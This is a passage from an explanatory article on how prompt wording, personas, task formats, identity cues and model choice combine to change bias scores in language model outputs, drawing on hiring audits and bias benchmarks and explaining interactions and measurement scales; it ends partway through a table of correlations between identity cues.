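# How biases from prompts, personas and models combine in language model outputs

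## What bias, personas and interactions are

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. It learns this from a very large body of writing, and its developers then train it to follow instructions and decline some of them. The text given to the model is called the prompt. Companies and researchers use language models to screen job applications, write references, give advice and answer surveys in place of people. In each of these uses, the output may differ between women and men, or between Black and White people, even when nothing relevant to the task differs. Researchers call such a difference bias when it is systematic.

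The amount of bias in a language model's outputs depends on the wording of the prompt, any character the prompt tells the model to play, and the choice of model. Several of these often change together, for instance when a company rewrites its prompt and moves to a new model in the same week. Their effects may add up, but they may also amplify, cancel or reverse one another, in which case testing each change on its own gives a wrong prediction of their combined effect.

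### A model that screens job applicants

Hiring is a convenient example because economists have long tested human employers by sending them matched fictitious applications. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied the same method to fourteen language models, using four pairs of candidates for each of about 6,000 real American job adverts. Each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one candidate had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black name. The prompt began "You are an HR hiring manager screening a job application" and asked for a one-word answer, either "yes" to advance the candidate to a phone screen or "no" to reject them.

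The measure of bias is the share of White-named candidates who got a "yes" minus the share of Black-named candidates who did, in percentage points. With GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model from OpenAI, only the White-named candidate got a "yes" in 953 pairs, and only the Black-named candidate did in 443. In all the other pairs, both candidates got the same answer. The difference of 510, divided by 24,024 pairs, gives a gap of 2.12 points in favour of White names. This gap is a bias score, a number that summarises how differently a model treats groups, or how often it endorses stereotypes, on a specified test.

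A claim that a model prefers men or women has to specify the task. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) also gave models matched résumés, 2,484 of them in twelve versions each, but asked for a salary estimate. All five models gave the male versions a higher average salary, by roughly 1% to 3%. In Gao and colleagues' callback test, every model from 2024 or later with complete gender data either advanced women more often or showed no clear gap. These results don't contradict each other, because the two studies used different prompts, changed different things on the résumés and had only some models in common.

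Gao and colleagues changed only the name. The résumés in the other study differed in name, title (Mr., Mrs. or Ms.), pronouns and a few gendered descriptions, such as "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women. These are all identity cues, meaning anything in a prompt that signals a person's group. Dialects and statements such as "I am gay" are also identity cues. A bias test varies the identity cue and keeps the rest of the prompt the same to see the gap. The configuration is everything else used to produce an output: the wording of the prompt, the persona, the model and the sampling settings. The best-known sampling setting is temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. At temperature zero, which Gao and colleagues used, the model picks the most likely word each time.

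### Personas and their uses

A persona is a character or identity that the prompt tells the model to adopt or attributes to a person in the task. Keita and colleagues told the models to adopt two personas. The "regular recruiter" has four to ten years of experience, works under time pressure and has had no anti-bias training. The "senior HR expert" has ten to twenty-five years of experience, follows standardised salary frameworks and has had ethics or fairness training. Every model received every résumé under both personas.

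The second kind appears in *LLM GerryMandering*, where Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) described ten thousand invented Indian people to a set of models and, without giving the models a role to play, asked them to rate each person's personality and mood. The described person may also be the user. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) argue that most bias tests examine how a model judges someone else and leave out how it treats the user, even though assistants now keep names and past conversations between sessions. A model could pass every test about applicants and still give more hesitant career advice to users with certain names.

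Personas have three main uses. Companies build them into products, such as a patient tutor or a brisk travel agent. Social scientists use them to simulate survey respondents. The prompt describes a person, such as a 60-year-old rural conservative, and the model answers a questionnaire as that person would. A set of such answers is called a silicon sample. In *Recalibrating the Compass*, Peng and Yang (2025) trace how this work began with American elections, where good survey data exist for comparison, and then spread to health, climate and media habits. They also urge researchers to treat the prompt, the model and the output format as experimental variables instead of background choices. Finally, auditors use personas in bias tests because a role can reveal differences that a direct question does not.

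### Main effects and interactions

A study that varies more than one part of the configuration can measure the effect of each part alone or of the parts together. A main effect is the average change that one factor makes, taken over all settings of the other factors. In the study by Keita and colleagues, changing the persona from the regular recruiter to the senior expert raised the average salary for both genders together by $2,930 with GPT-3.5, $3,970 with DeepSeek and $6,960 with Llama, but lowered it by $310 with GPT-4o-mini and $9,310 with Mistral. The main effect of the persona over these five models is therefore a rise of about $850, which does not describe any of them well.

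What the average hides here is an interaction, the part of a combined effect that the separate effects, added together, do not predict. The simplest case has two factors with two settings each. Say a company is considering a new prompt and a new persona, and the outcome is the probability that the model rejects an applicant. Write p₀₀ for that probability with neither change, p₁₀ with the new prompt alone, p₀₁ with the new persona alone, and p₁₁ with both. The two-way contrast is

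p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀

The formula adds the baseline back at the end because each of the two subtracted terms already contains it. If the result is zero, the effects add. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014), written for epidemiologists, calls a positive result super-additive (the combination does more than the sum of its parts) and a negative one sub-additive. The calculation requires all four probabilities, so the experiment needs a crossed design, one that tests every setting of one factor with every setting of the other. A company that tests the new persona only together with the new prompt cannot compute the contrast.

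Two biases that simply add together can look like an interaction. Rahul and colleagues give the example of a model that rates women 3 points higher on anxiety than men, and Muslims 4 points higher on depression than Hindus. If the two effects just add, a Muslim woman scores 3 points higher on anxiety and 4 points higher on depression than a Hindu man, a straight-line distance of 5 points. That distance is larger than either identity would produce alone, even though the effects don't interact. A larger gap is therefore not enough to show intersectional bias, meaning treatment of people with several identities that differs from what each identity alone would predict.

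So far the outcome has been a salary or a rejection rate. Bias adds a layer, because a bias score is already a difference between groups. A persona that lifts every salary by $5,000 changes the outcome a lot and the bias score, in dollars, not at all. For the persona to change the bias, the gap between men and women must differ from one persona to the other:

(men − women, senior expert) − (men − women, regular recruiter)

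This is a two-way contrast between gender and persona, which Keita and colleagues compute for each candidate and then average. When they told the models to base the salary on the name only, DeepSeek's gap was $3,486 with the regular recruiter and $2,597 with the senior expert, a contrast of about −$900. When they asked for a salary based on the entire profile, DeepSeek's contrast was only −$161, which could be due to chance.

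The claim that the senior expert reduces DeepSeek's bias more under the name-only instruction than under the full-profile one compares two such contrasts, −$900 and −$161. The difference, about −$740, is a three-way contrast between gender, persona and prompt, calculated from eight averages. The claim that this pattern is stronger in DeepSeek than in GPT-4o-mini also requires GPT-4o-mini's three-way contrast, which is about −$110 (−$250 minus −$144). Subtracting that from DeepSeek's gives about −$630, a four-way contrast calculated from sixteen averages. Each average carries some noise, so high-order claims need a lot of data. Keita and colleagues call a difference between subgroups an interaction only when they have tested it directly. By that standard, these three-way and four-way figures are only arithmetic on published averages.

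People make four-way claims in ordinary speech without noticing, such as "This persona makes the bias worse with our new prompt, but only in the new model."

### Whether effects add depends on the scale

The meaning of "add" is complicated. In an invented example, an applicant has a 10% probability of an adverse decision at baseline, 20% with the new prompt alone, and 20% with the new persona alone. Each change raises the probability by 10 percentage points, so adding both increases to the baseline probability predicts 30% for the two together.

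Statisticians often work instead with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. Each change alone raises the probability from 10% to 20%, which multiplies the odds by 2.25, from 1/9 to 1/4. Making both changes then gives odds of 1/9 × 2.25 × 2.25 = 0.5625, or a probability of 36%. This is the same as adding log-odds, since multiplying odds adds their logarithms. A third option is to assume that each change doubles the probability, which predicts 40%.

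Suppose the company runs the combination and observes 36%.

| Scale | Prediction for both changes | What an observed 36% means |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 30% | Super-additive, by 6 points |
| Log-odds | 36% | No interaction |
| Ratio of probabilities | 40% | Less than the two ratios multiplied |

The data are the same in every row. VanderWeele and Knol show that this also happens with real figures on lung cancer. The risk was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.95% for smokers, 0.67% for people exposed to asbestos and 4.5% for people with both. Measured in differences, the combined effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects by about 3 percentage points. Measured in ratios, it is only 0.78 of the product of the separate effects. They also state that if both factors have any effect, the absence of interaction on the additive scale implies an interaction on the ratio scale, and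 vice versa. Saying that two factors "interact" without naming the scale therefore tells the reader little more than that both have an effect.

The right scale depends on what the number is for. Probabilities suit questions about how many people a system affects. Among 10,000 applicants, the additive forecast is 3,000 adverse decisions, but the company would see 3,600, and those 600 extra people are affected whichever scale is used. Epidemiologists prefer differences in probability for this reason when they advise on public health, and the same reason applies to an employer or regulator who wants to know the harm from a new configuration.

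Log-odds suit questions about the model's underlying leaning when the baseline rates differ widely. A one-point move from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, while one from 50% to 51% barely changes them. Log-odds also have no upper or lower limit, so predictions made on that scale never exceed 100% when converted back to probabilities. Using them this way requires assuming that a continuous tendency lies behind the yes-or-no answers and that a particular curve links the two. Loftus argued in *On interpretation of interactions* (1978) that response probabilities in memory experiments are interesting only as evidence about something underneath, so the researcher has to specify how the two are related.

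Ratios are also useful, mainly when two causes act one after the other. If an applicant must pass a filter and then a separate ranking, the pass rates multiply.

The choice of scale can reverse a practical conclusion. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, by Rohrer and Arslan, simulates a company whose mentoring scheme cuts resignations from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote staff and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site staff. The scheme prevents far more resignations on site, about 14 per hundred employees against 3 for remote staff. But the relative reduction is much larger for remote staff, 76% against 30%, and the effect in log-odds is also larger for them. Rohrer and Arslan don't favor either scale. A company that wants to keep as many people as possible this year should mentor on-site staff, while one that expects the high on-site resignation rate to be temporary might use the log-odds. They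 add that psychologists tend to use log-odds out of habit, and sociologists and economists probabilities, usually without giving a reason.

In the hiring data, too, whether a persona reduces bias depends on the measure. Keita and colleagues gave Mistral a fairness-trained senior expert persona and instructed the model to use the name only. The persona narrowed the gender gap by $490. But when they counted only how often the male version got the higher figure, regardless of the amount, the imbalance between men and women grew.

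Some interactions remain under any such change of scale. If a persona raises the rejection rate under one prompt and lowers it under another, its effects point in opposite directions on every such scale. Statisticians call this a crossover. Another kind matters more for bias, because it creates a gap between groups only when a prompt and a persona are combined. Suppose the figures above, 10%, 20%, 20% and 36%, are for women, and the figures for men are 10%, 20%, 20% and 30%. The two groups' figures match at baseline, with the new prompt alone and with the new persona alone, so an auditor who tested the prompt and the persona separately would find no bias. Combining them produces a gap of 6 percentage points. Figures that are equal on one scale are equal on every other, so this three-way interaction remains whatever the units.

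Interactions without such a pattern need more care. VanderWeele and Knol recommend that researchers almost always report both additive and multiplicative measures, but researchers seldom do. In a sample of 75 epidemiological studies they cite, about 60% looked at interactions in some form and only one gave an additive measure, probably because standard software prints multiplicative measures.

### Why effects may fail to add

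A language model processes the persona and the task together as parts of one prompt, so there is no particular reason to expect their effects to be additive. Four general mechanisms can make them non-additive.

Two effects can fail to add up because the scale has a limit. A rating of 9 on a scale from 1 to 10 can rise by only one point, so two changes that would each add a point cannot add two together. Limits affect bias scores less obviously, because the gap between two groups shrinks as both approach 0% or 100%. Suppose a model advances 50% of women and 60% of men under a lenient recruiter persona, and 2% of women and about 3% of men under a strict one. The strict persona reduces the gap from 10 percentage points to about 1. But the odds of advancing are 1.5 times as high for men as for women under both personas, and the ratio of a man's chance to a woman's rises from 1.2 to almost 1.5.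 The strict persona made the model stricter with everyone, but the gap in points is not enough to determine whether it made the model fairer.

Thresholds are a second cause of interactions. Suppose the model in effect gives each applicant a score and says "yes" above 70. An applicant at 75 loses 3 points through the new prompt and 3 through the new persona. Either change alone leaves the applicant at 72, still a "yes", but both together lead to 69 and a "no". The effects on the score simply add, yet the decision changes only when both are present. For an applicant at 72, either change alone is enough for a "no", and adding the other doesn't alter the decision. In the callback test of Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers for the two names in 5.8% of pairs. The name may have shifted the model's leaning in many of the other pairs too, but by too little to change the answer.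 Rating scales are a milder case because they have several thresholds instead of one. Rahul and colleagues built artificial data with no interactions, rounded them to the usual four or five answer categories, and found that the rounding alone created interactions in about 3 of 738 combinations of identities.

A third cause is that a word's meaning depends on its context. "Aggressive" is praise in an advert for a sales job but a warning in one for a nursery job. Identity cues are especially prone to this because most convey several things at once. Abeliuk and colleagues point out that a name like María Quispe signals both ethnicity and social status in Chile, and that a user who mentions being "VP of Strategy at a consulting firm" reveals both high rank and a field of interest, which may legitimately shape the answer. A prompt about salaries could make the name's link to status matter more,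 while a prompt about family customs could do the same for ethnicity, so the same name could produce gaps of different sizes or in different directions.

This last mechanism is plausible but does not operate everywhere. Keita and colleagues crossed the names and pronouns with the gendered descriptions in 300 résumés, so that some applicants had a man's name and a description from the women's list. If a description had meant something different beside a man's name than beside a woman's, the two factors would have interacted. They tested eight combinations of model and persona and found one statistically clear interaction, in Mistral with the regular recruiter. In the other seven, they could not distinguish the result from simple addition, although 300 résumés may have been too few to detect a small interaction.

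Safety training is the fourth cause. Developers train models not to discriminate, but this may work for some phrasings and not others. Drawing on earlier experiments, Abeliuk and colleagues warn that directly mentioning an attribute such as race can trigger safeguards that mask how the model otherwise behaves. In the hiring example, a prompt that states "the applicant is Black" might yield equal answers while a name alone still produces a gap. A persona that widens the gap would then do so only for names, an interaction that arises because the safeguard removes the gap for stated labels.

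There is some evidence that what a model learns late in training depends more on phrasing. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) tested four models on thousands of opinion questions, first asked directly and then placed in thirty different scenarios each. Depending on the model, 36% to 78% of the questions produced a consistent leaning when asked directly, and only about a quarter of those leanings persisted across the scenarios. In one model whose developers had published every stage of its training, the persistent leanings were mostly present from the start, while those that disappeared when the questions were reworded kept growing with each later stage. This is consistent with the idea that safeguards are tied to phrasing but doesn't prove it, because the study measured leanings on opinion questions rather than gaps between groups of people, and the later stages teach much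 besides safety.

### The other meaning of "nonlinear"

Writers on bias sometimes call all of this nonlinear, which causes confusion because the same literature also uses the word for uneven change from one model release to the next. In *When LLMs Imagine People*, Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026) had twelve models invent 10,000 people each and measured how strongly attributes such as gender and occupation were associated. They describe bias as evolving "nonlinearly across model generations", meaning that it fell in some releases and came back in later ones. The OpenAI models tested by Gao and colleagues also changed unevenly, from a gap of 2.12 points in favour of White names in 2023 to 0.61 points in favour of Black names in 2024 and no gap distinguishable from zero in 2026.

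It is unclear how common such uneven trends are. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) compared three successive Llama releases as simulated respondents and found that the newest was the worst, although it used only fourteen pairs of survey questions. By contrast, *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) compared major versions from the same companies on several undesirable tendencies and found that the newer version scored lower in 26 of 30 comparisons. Minor updates showed no pattern of improvement or decline.

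How bias changes across model releases involves only one factor, the release, whereas an interaction needs a second, such as the persona. Bias could rise and fall from release to release while a given persona adds the same two points every time. The trend is then uneven, but the persona and the model do not interact. They do interact if a persona that was harmless in the old model doubles the bias gap in the new one, even if bias falls smoothly from year to year. "Non-additive" is the clearer word for this second case.

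## How prompt wording and task format change a bias score

Every bias test has some content, such as the stereotype that men are better suited than women to careers in science, and a way of asking about it. The wording can change while the meaning stays the same, as in "Do you agree with this statement?" and "Is this a statement you agree with?" The answer format can be yes or no, a rating from 1 to 5, a list of options or free text. The task can also change, for example from stating agreement to completing a sentence or picking the more natural of two sentences. A prompt can give the model a role, such as sociologist or policy maker, or be written in an approving or indignant tone. Testers can also reword the persona or the identity cue, which has its own effects.

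A bias score that changes between two synonymous questions suggests an unstable measurement, because a model with a consistent view should answer both alike. When the score changes between tasks, the tasks may be measuring different things, even if they cover the same stereotype. For example, a model could reject a stereotype when asked about it but still rate the stereotyped sentence as more natural because people write such sentences more often.

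### Early evidence that prompts reorder models

Much of this research uses the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, or BBQ. In one of its items, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the model has to say who the secretary was. The ambiguous version gives no further facts, so the right answer is "not enough information". Another version adds a sentence that identifies the secretary. On ambiguous items, the bias score is the percentage of answers that fit the stereotype minus the percentage that go against it.

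*Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations* (Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki, 2024) tested twelve models of the Llama 2 generation on 2,016 gender items. The nine prompt formats differed only in the instruction and in whether the options had capital or small letters. On ambiguous items, the gap between a model's lowest and highest scores across formats was 5 to 12 points. The ranking of the models also changed with the format. The twelve scores on ambiguous items had a correlation of 0.77 between the two most similar formats but −0.18 between the two least similar, so the order in one of those two gave almost no information about the order in the other.

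They then added twelve instructions against stereotyping, such as a note that the sentence does not rely on stereotypes. In every model, the effects of these instructions had a zero or negative correlation between some pairs of formats. An instruction that reduced bias in one format could increase it in another, so these two parts of the prompt interact. But an instruction rarely moved a bias score by more than three points on average across formats, so some of the reversals may be noise.

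The reordering of models is probably exaggerated too. Even with four worked examples in the prompt, six of the twelve models chose the right answer about a third of the time, which is no better than guessing among three options, so ranking those models by bias produces mostly noise. Hida and colleagues also took the option letter with the highest probability as the model's answer, instead of letting the model write its answer.

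That scoring method can create instability by itself. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested accuracy on knowledge and reasoning questions with twelve prompt templates. On one set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy when scored by probability ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a judge model (a language model that scores another's outputs) instead compared the written answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to half a point, and the average correlation between the templates' rankings of four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92. Wording could more easily change answers to ambiguous bias items, because they give the model no basis for choosing an answer, whereas these questions have right answers.

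### Synonymous questions in newer models

*BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) reports a much larger test of eight mostly newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and LLaMA-3 70B. The test used 200 stereotype statements, twenty for each of ten categories such as age, disability, and gender combined with ethnicity. Each statement went into 401 templates, which are prompts with a slot for the statement, giving 641,600 responses across the eight models. One template was neutral, and the other 400 covered twenty conditions: five tasks, five roles, five emotional tones and five sources for the belief, such as the media or a famous figure.

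A separate experiment tested the effect of wording alone, using five synonymous yes-or-no questions about agreement with a statement, all at temperature zero. In 274 (17.1%) of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement, the model did not give the same answer to all five questions.

Some of those answers would have changed without any rewording, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. To measure this, Gan and colleagues sent an identical prompt three times for 40 of the statements, and 6.3% of the answers changed. An answer has more chances to change across five wordings than across three calls, so the fair comparison is with three wordings. Across all ten possible sets of three wordings, an average of 10.5% changed. More than half of the instability that an auditor might attribute to wording therefore also occurred when the wording stayed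 the same.

The remaining 4 points are uncertain. The 95% interval is 1.0 to 7.5 points if every combination of model and statement is treated as independent. It widens to −0.5 to 9.0, which includes zero, after accounting for the fact that answers from the same model resemble each other. In at least one model, answers differed more often between identical calls than between reworded ones.

The bias score here is the percentage of stereotypes a model agrees with. Across the five question wordings, it varied by 5 points for GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, by 14 points for LLaMA-3 70B, and by amounts in between for the other six models. The ranking of the eight models hardly changed. Four of the wordings each reversed at most one of the 28 pairs of models, compared with the ranking based on all five wordings. The fifth, "Taking the statement as written, do you agree with it?", reversed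 four pairs, and no model moved by more than two places.

Scores can move this much without reordering the models because a wording that makes every model more agreeable raises all their scores together, which is a main effect. Two models swap places only if the wording shifts their scores by different amounts and that difference is larger than the original gap between them. Wording therefore matters a great deal when reporting that a model endorses 12% of stereotypes or examining its answer to a single item, but less when finding out which of two models endorses more, unless their scores are close.

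Studies of accuracy differ on whether rewording prompts changes how models rank. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that paraphrasing lowered models' scores but largely preserved their ranking. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that a single change that kept the meaning altered the ranking in 63% of cases. But their changes included typos and stray spaces, which lowered most models' scores more than paraphrases did. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points to the worst word-level change and 0.4 to the worst paraphrase, although GPT-5 lost 5.7 points to paraphrases. The *Brittlebench* team also ran each prompt only once, so their figures include the kind of background variation that Gan and colleagues measured by repeating identical calls.

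Some evidence suggests that bias survives rewording in more recent models. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) had GPT-6 Luna rate places on qualities such as how intelligent their inhabitants are. The model gave lower ratings to places with higher infant mortality, and it still did so with a reworded introduction, paraphrased topics and a coarser scale. The pattern did not hold with a reversed scale, on which 0 stood for the highest level.

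The stable ranking in Gan and colleagues' wording experiment did not hold under bigger changes to the prompt. GPT-OSS 20B agreed with the fewest stereotypes under all five wordings. In the main experiment, averaged over the eighteen conditions that produce a clear choice, GPT-OSS 20B had the highest score of the eight models, 26.2%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest, 3.6%. Most of those conditions still asked for a yes or no, but added a role, a tone or a source for the belief.

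### Answer formats

The answer format can reverse a ranking even when the items stay the same. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) tested three small open models on 360 BBQ items, presented as multiple choice, rating scales and free-text questions. The scores for ambiguous items are below, where positive numbers mean a lean towards the stereotype.

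| Model | Multiple choice | Rating scale | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +16.4 | +2.8 | +1.4 |
| Llama 8B | +15.7 | +2.5 | +7.9 |
| Gemma 12B | +10.8 | −0.1 | +9.2 |

Mistral has the highest bias score in multiple choice, narrowly ahead of Llama, and the lowest in free text. The main reason is how often each model answered "unknown", which is the correct answer to ambiguous items. Mistral did so on 64% of these items in multiple choice and 98% in free text, while Gemma's rate fell from 79% to 66%. An "unknown" answer shows no bias, so it lowers a model's score regardless of which way the model would have leaned.

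The low scores on the rating scale have a different cause. Gemma scored almost zero because its extreme ratings cancelled out in the average. 24% of its ratings strongly agreed with the stereotype, and nearly as many were equally extreme in the opposite direction. Merzlyakova and colleagues warn that the rating scores are only roughly comparable to the others, since a model may disagree with a statement just because the story doesn't support it.

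In multiple-choice tasks, even the order of the options can change the bias score. On items with labels such as "man" and "woman", Mistral's score ranged from 7.4 to 30.7 depending on the order. The three models tested have only 7 to 12 billion parameters, so larger models' scores may vary less.

### Task types

Gan and colleagues also turned their 200 statements into four kinds of task modelled on existing benchmarks. In one, the model completed a sentence or chose between two people in a scenario. In the others, it answered a question about a short story, picked the more coherent continuation of a text, or picked the more natural of two sentences. In nine of the 28 pairs of models, which model picked the stereotyped answer more often depended on the task. GPT-5.4 picked it 7 points less often than LLaMA-3 70B on the story questions, but 24 points more often on the natural-sentence task.

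Some of the nine reversals are better supported than others. In five, the 95% intervals lie clearly on opposite sides of zero in at least two tasks, and two others disappear if differences under 2 points count as ties. Reviewers found serious errors in 17 of the 200 converted items they checked, but excluding these did not remove any of the nine reversals. Even so, the task affected the ranking more than the wording did. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, ranged from 0.43 to 0.86 between pairs of tasks and from 0.71 to 0.98 between each of the five wordings and their pooled ranking.

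A likely reason is that the models are answering different questions in the two tasks. Gan and colleagues checked 200 prompts that offered a choice between two people and found no question about whether the model agreed with the stereotype. They then chose five statements for which the two kinds of question had given different results in three models. The models rejected the stereotype all 15 times when asked directly whether they agreed with it, but picked the stereotyped option 14 times when they had to choose between two people.

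Even small edits to a prompt can change the question. *Social Bias in Chinese Large Language Models under Social Media Expressions* (2026) compared three versions of a prompt about what people believe. The first was about the proportion of people who hold a view, the second about how prevalent it is in discussion, and the third about endorsement. An auditor could easily have taken them for paraphrases, but the answers to the different versions had correlations of only 0.18 to 0.47. The sample was small, with fifteen items tested in one model.

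Mentioning gender in a prompt can also change the score. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, asked six open models to complete prompts about people with features such as long hair. Some prompts asked for "the word" that comes to mind and others for "the gendered pronoun". The models shifted from "he" towards "they" when the prompt mentioned gender or gave an explicit instruction. When Gao and Kreiss made gender more prominent in the prompts of two earlier bias benchmarks, the scores changed considerably and sometimes reversed. They think models may have learned how people write in bias tests, but they don't claim that the models know they are being tested.

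Bias scores also depend on whether the prompt asks the model to judge people one at a time or to compare them. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a school that needs a maths teacher. The prompt can ask separately whether the school should hire Mary and whether it should hire James, or it can ask which of the two to hire. In ten models, comparisons mostly produced larger gaps between groups than separate judgements did. This difference disappeared when the prompt contained enough information to settle the answer.

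The effect of asking a model to reason step by step before answering also depended on the task format. In the clearest case, Llama 3.1 70B had to decide who should receive some benefit. When it judged people one at a time, it favoured neither men nor women, with or without reasoning. When it had to choose between a man and a woman, it picked the woman about 62% of the time without reasoning and 89% with it. Qwen3 30B showed almost no preference on the same benchmark in any of the four combinations of format and reasoning, so the size of this interaction depends on the model.

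A threshold may explain part of this, since a model with a slight preference can still say yes to everyone when it judges people one at a time, but not when it has to pick one. That doesn't explain why reasoning makes the preference stronger, and Marcuzzi and colleagues did not examine the models' internals to find out. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the preferences varied less across the 54 rewordings they tested when the models reasoned first.

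### A forced choice and the reason given for it

A single response can contain evidence both for and against bias. Gan and colleagues collected 8,000 responses, each of which had to give a choice and then a written reason, and had three judge models decide whether each reason endorsed the stereotype. GPT-OSS 20B had to complete the sentence "___ is better suited for careers in STEM" with MAN or WOMAN. It chose MAN, but explained that the sentence reflects "a common but inaccurate bias".

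In 34.2% of the 7,959 responses with a usable choice and reason, only one of the two was stereotyped. It was the choice in 31.2% of responses and the reason in 3.0%. An auditor who counts stereotyped choices would therefore report much more bias than one who counts stereotyped reasons.

A model that must write MAN or WOMAN can reject the sentence only in its reason, and it may have chosen the word it thought the writer intended. Its choice therefore doesn't necessarily reveal a bias that the reason hides, and Gan and colleagues treat neither answer as the true one. The judge models also made mistakes, agreeing with human coders on 76% of the reasons in a deliberately difficult sample. These errors don't explain the gap between choices and reasons, since the disagreement was still 31.3% in cases where all three judges agreed.

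### When parts of the prompt interact

Gan and colleagues changed only one of task, role and tone at a time, so their 641,600 responses cannot be used to test whether these factors interact. Their templates include an indignant yes-or-no question and a neutral sentence completion, but not the indignant sentence completion needed for p₁₁ in the two-way contrast.

They therefore reanalysed a smaller crossed experiment with three tasks, two sources for the belief, two roles and two tones. Seven models answered all 200 statements in the 24 combinations. The analysis uses eta squared, the share of the total variation in the answers that goes with one factor or one interaction:

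η² = (sum of squares for the effect) / (total sum of squares)

Each answer counts as 1 if it is stereotyped and 0 if not. The total is the sum of the squared differences between each answer and the overall average. For an interaction, the numerator is the same sum, but with each answer's difference replaced by the part of its combination's average that the main effects do not predict.

Task explained the most variation, with an eta squared of 8.68%, followed by the interaction between task and tone at 4.65%. That interaction explained almost five times as much variation as tone by itself (0.96%), so testing tone in a single task could have given a misleading idea of its effect in the others.

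A share of 4.65% can reflect a large effect, because yes-or-no answers vary so much that even large effects have a small eta squared. In an invented example, an indignant tone raises stereotyped answers from 40% to 60% in one task and lowers them from 60% to 40% in another. The main effect of tone is zero because the two changes cancel out, and the interaction has an eta squared of only 0.04. Each combination of tone and task is 10 percentage points from the average, so the interaction accounts for a variance of 0.01 (0.1²), out of a total of 0.25 for answers split evenly between 0 and 1.

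Eta squared does not show the direction of an effect, and it depends on which tasks and tones the researchers include. Its value for task and tone ranged from 0.0188 to 0.1134 across models. Gan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, so it is evidence that such interactions exist in these models, not an estimate of how common they are. Splitting variation into components like this can also help plan an audit.

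### Spreading a fixed number of questions

A tester who can collect only 200 answers per model could use one template for all 200 statements or spread the answers over many templates. Gan and colleagues simulated 10,000 audits of each kind from their existing responses. They compared each result with the model's average over all 360 templates in the eighteen conditions that produce a clear choice.

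Audits with a single template missed that average by 10.63 points, a large error when the averages lie between 3.6% and 26.2%. Drawing the 200 answers at random from all combinations of template and statement reduced the error to 1.86 points, and a stratified draw, which covered all eighteen conditions with equal weight, reduced it to 1.75. The single-template audits also put 20.6% of model pairs in the wrong order, compared with 4.8% for the random draw and 5.5% for the stratified one. Nearly all of the benefit comes from using many templates, and how carefully the tester distributes them matters little. Adding statements to a single-template audit cannot correct for an unusual template, because the template affects every answer.

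This result depends partly on which score is being estimated. An average over many templates is easier to estimate from many templates, and the equal weights do not reflect how often people use each kind of prompt. A company that will always run one fixed prompt needs the score for that prompt, and the average over 360 others could be a bad estimate of it.

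## How the way an identity is signalled changes the result

A prompt can signal identity through a stated label, a name, a dialect or an earlier conversation with a member of the group. If the model has to play the person, the prompt can also address it as "you", describe someone in the third person, or present the identity as answers in an interview. The examples below come from *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) and *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025), which both compared such methods.

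| Method | Example |
|---|---|
| Stated label | "User is a Black male" |
| Name | "User name is Tyrone" |
| Dialect | "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days" |
| Earlier conversation | A past question about converting a Cadillac Escalade to electric power |
| Second-person instruction | "You are a Hispanic woman" |
| Third-person instruction | "Think of a Hispanic woman" |
| Interview | An interviewer asks about gender and ethnicity, and the interviewee answers |

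Most bias tests use only one of these methods, and researchers then draw a conclusion about the group. They assume cues are interchangeable, so that a test with names would find the same bias as a test with labels. Using many prompts doesn't check this assumption if they all contain the same kind of cue. In *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2024), models gave less favourable advice about people with names common among racial minorities and women. The result held across 42 prompt templates, but all of them used names as the cue.

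### One question with four cues

Tonneau and colleagues tested the assumption on questions a user might ask a chatbot. They started with 501 prompts about whether to see a doctor, what starting salary to request, or whether someone had broken the law. The health and legal questions required a yes or no, and the salary questions required a number. The researchers then recombined symptoms, jobs, legal problems and cities to produce 14,440 questions.

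They asked each question without any cue and then with four kinds of cue:

- **Names** came from three published lists, each with 50 names for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. The name appeared in a note before the question, in the style of an assistant's memory.
- **Labels** appeared in the same kind of note, in 23 versions.
- **Dialect** meant African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. GPT-5 nano translated the questions, and a native speaker checked every translated part.
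- **Earlier conversations** were real exchanges between Americans and chatbots, from two datasets that record each person's race and gender.

The study paired each question with 200 names from every list and 200 conversations from every dataset, for a total of 14.8 million prompts. It tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2.

For each question, Tonneau and colleagues then calculated how far a cue moved the answer:

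shift = average answer with the cue − average answer without a cue

If a model answers "yes" 60% of the time without a cue and 75% of the time with Black names, the shift for that question is 15 percentage points. Two cues act alike if they shift answers to the same questions in the same direction. The correlation between their shifts measures this, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. The average correlations over models and tasks were as follows.

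| Shifts compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Two lists of names, same race | 0.99 |
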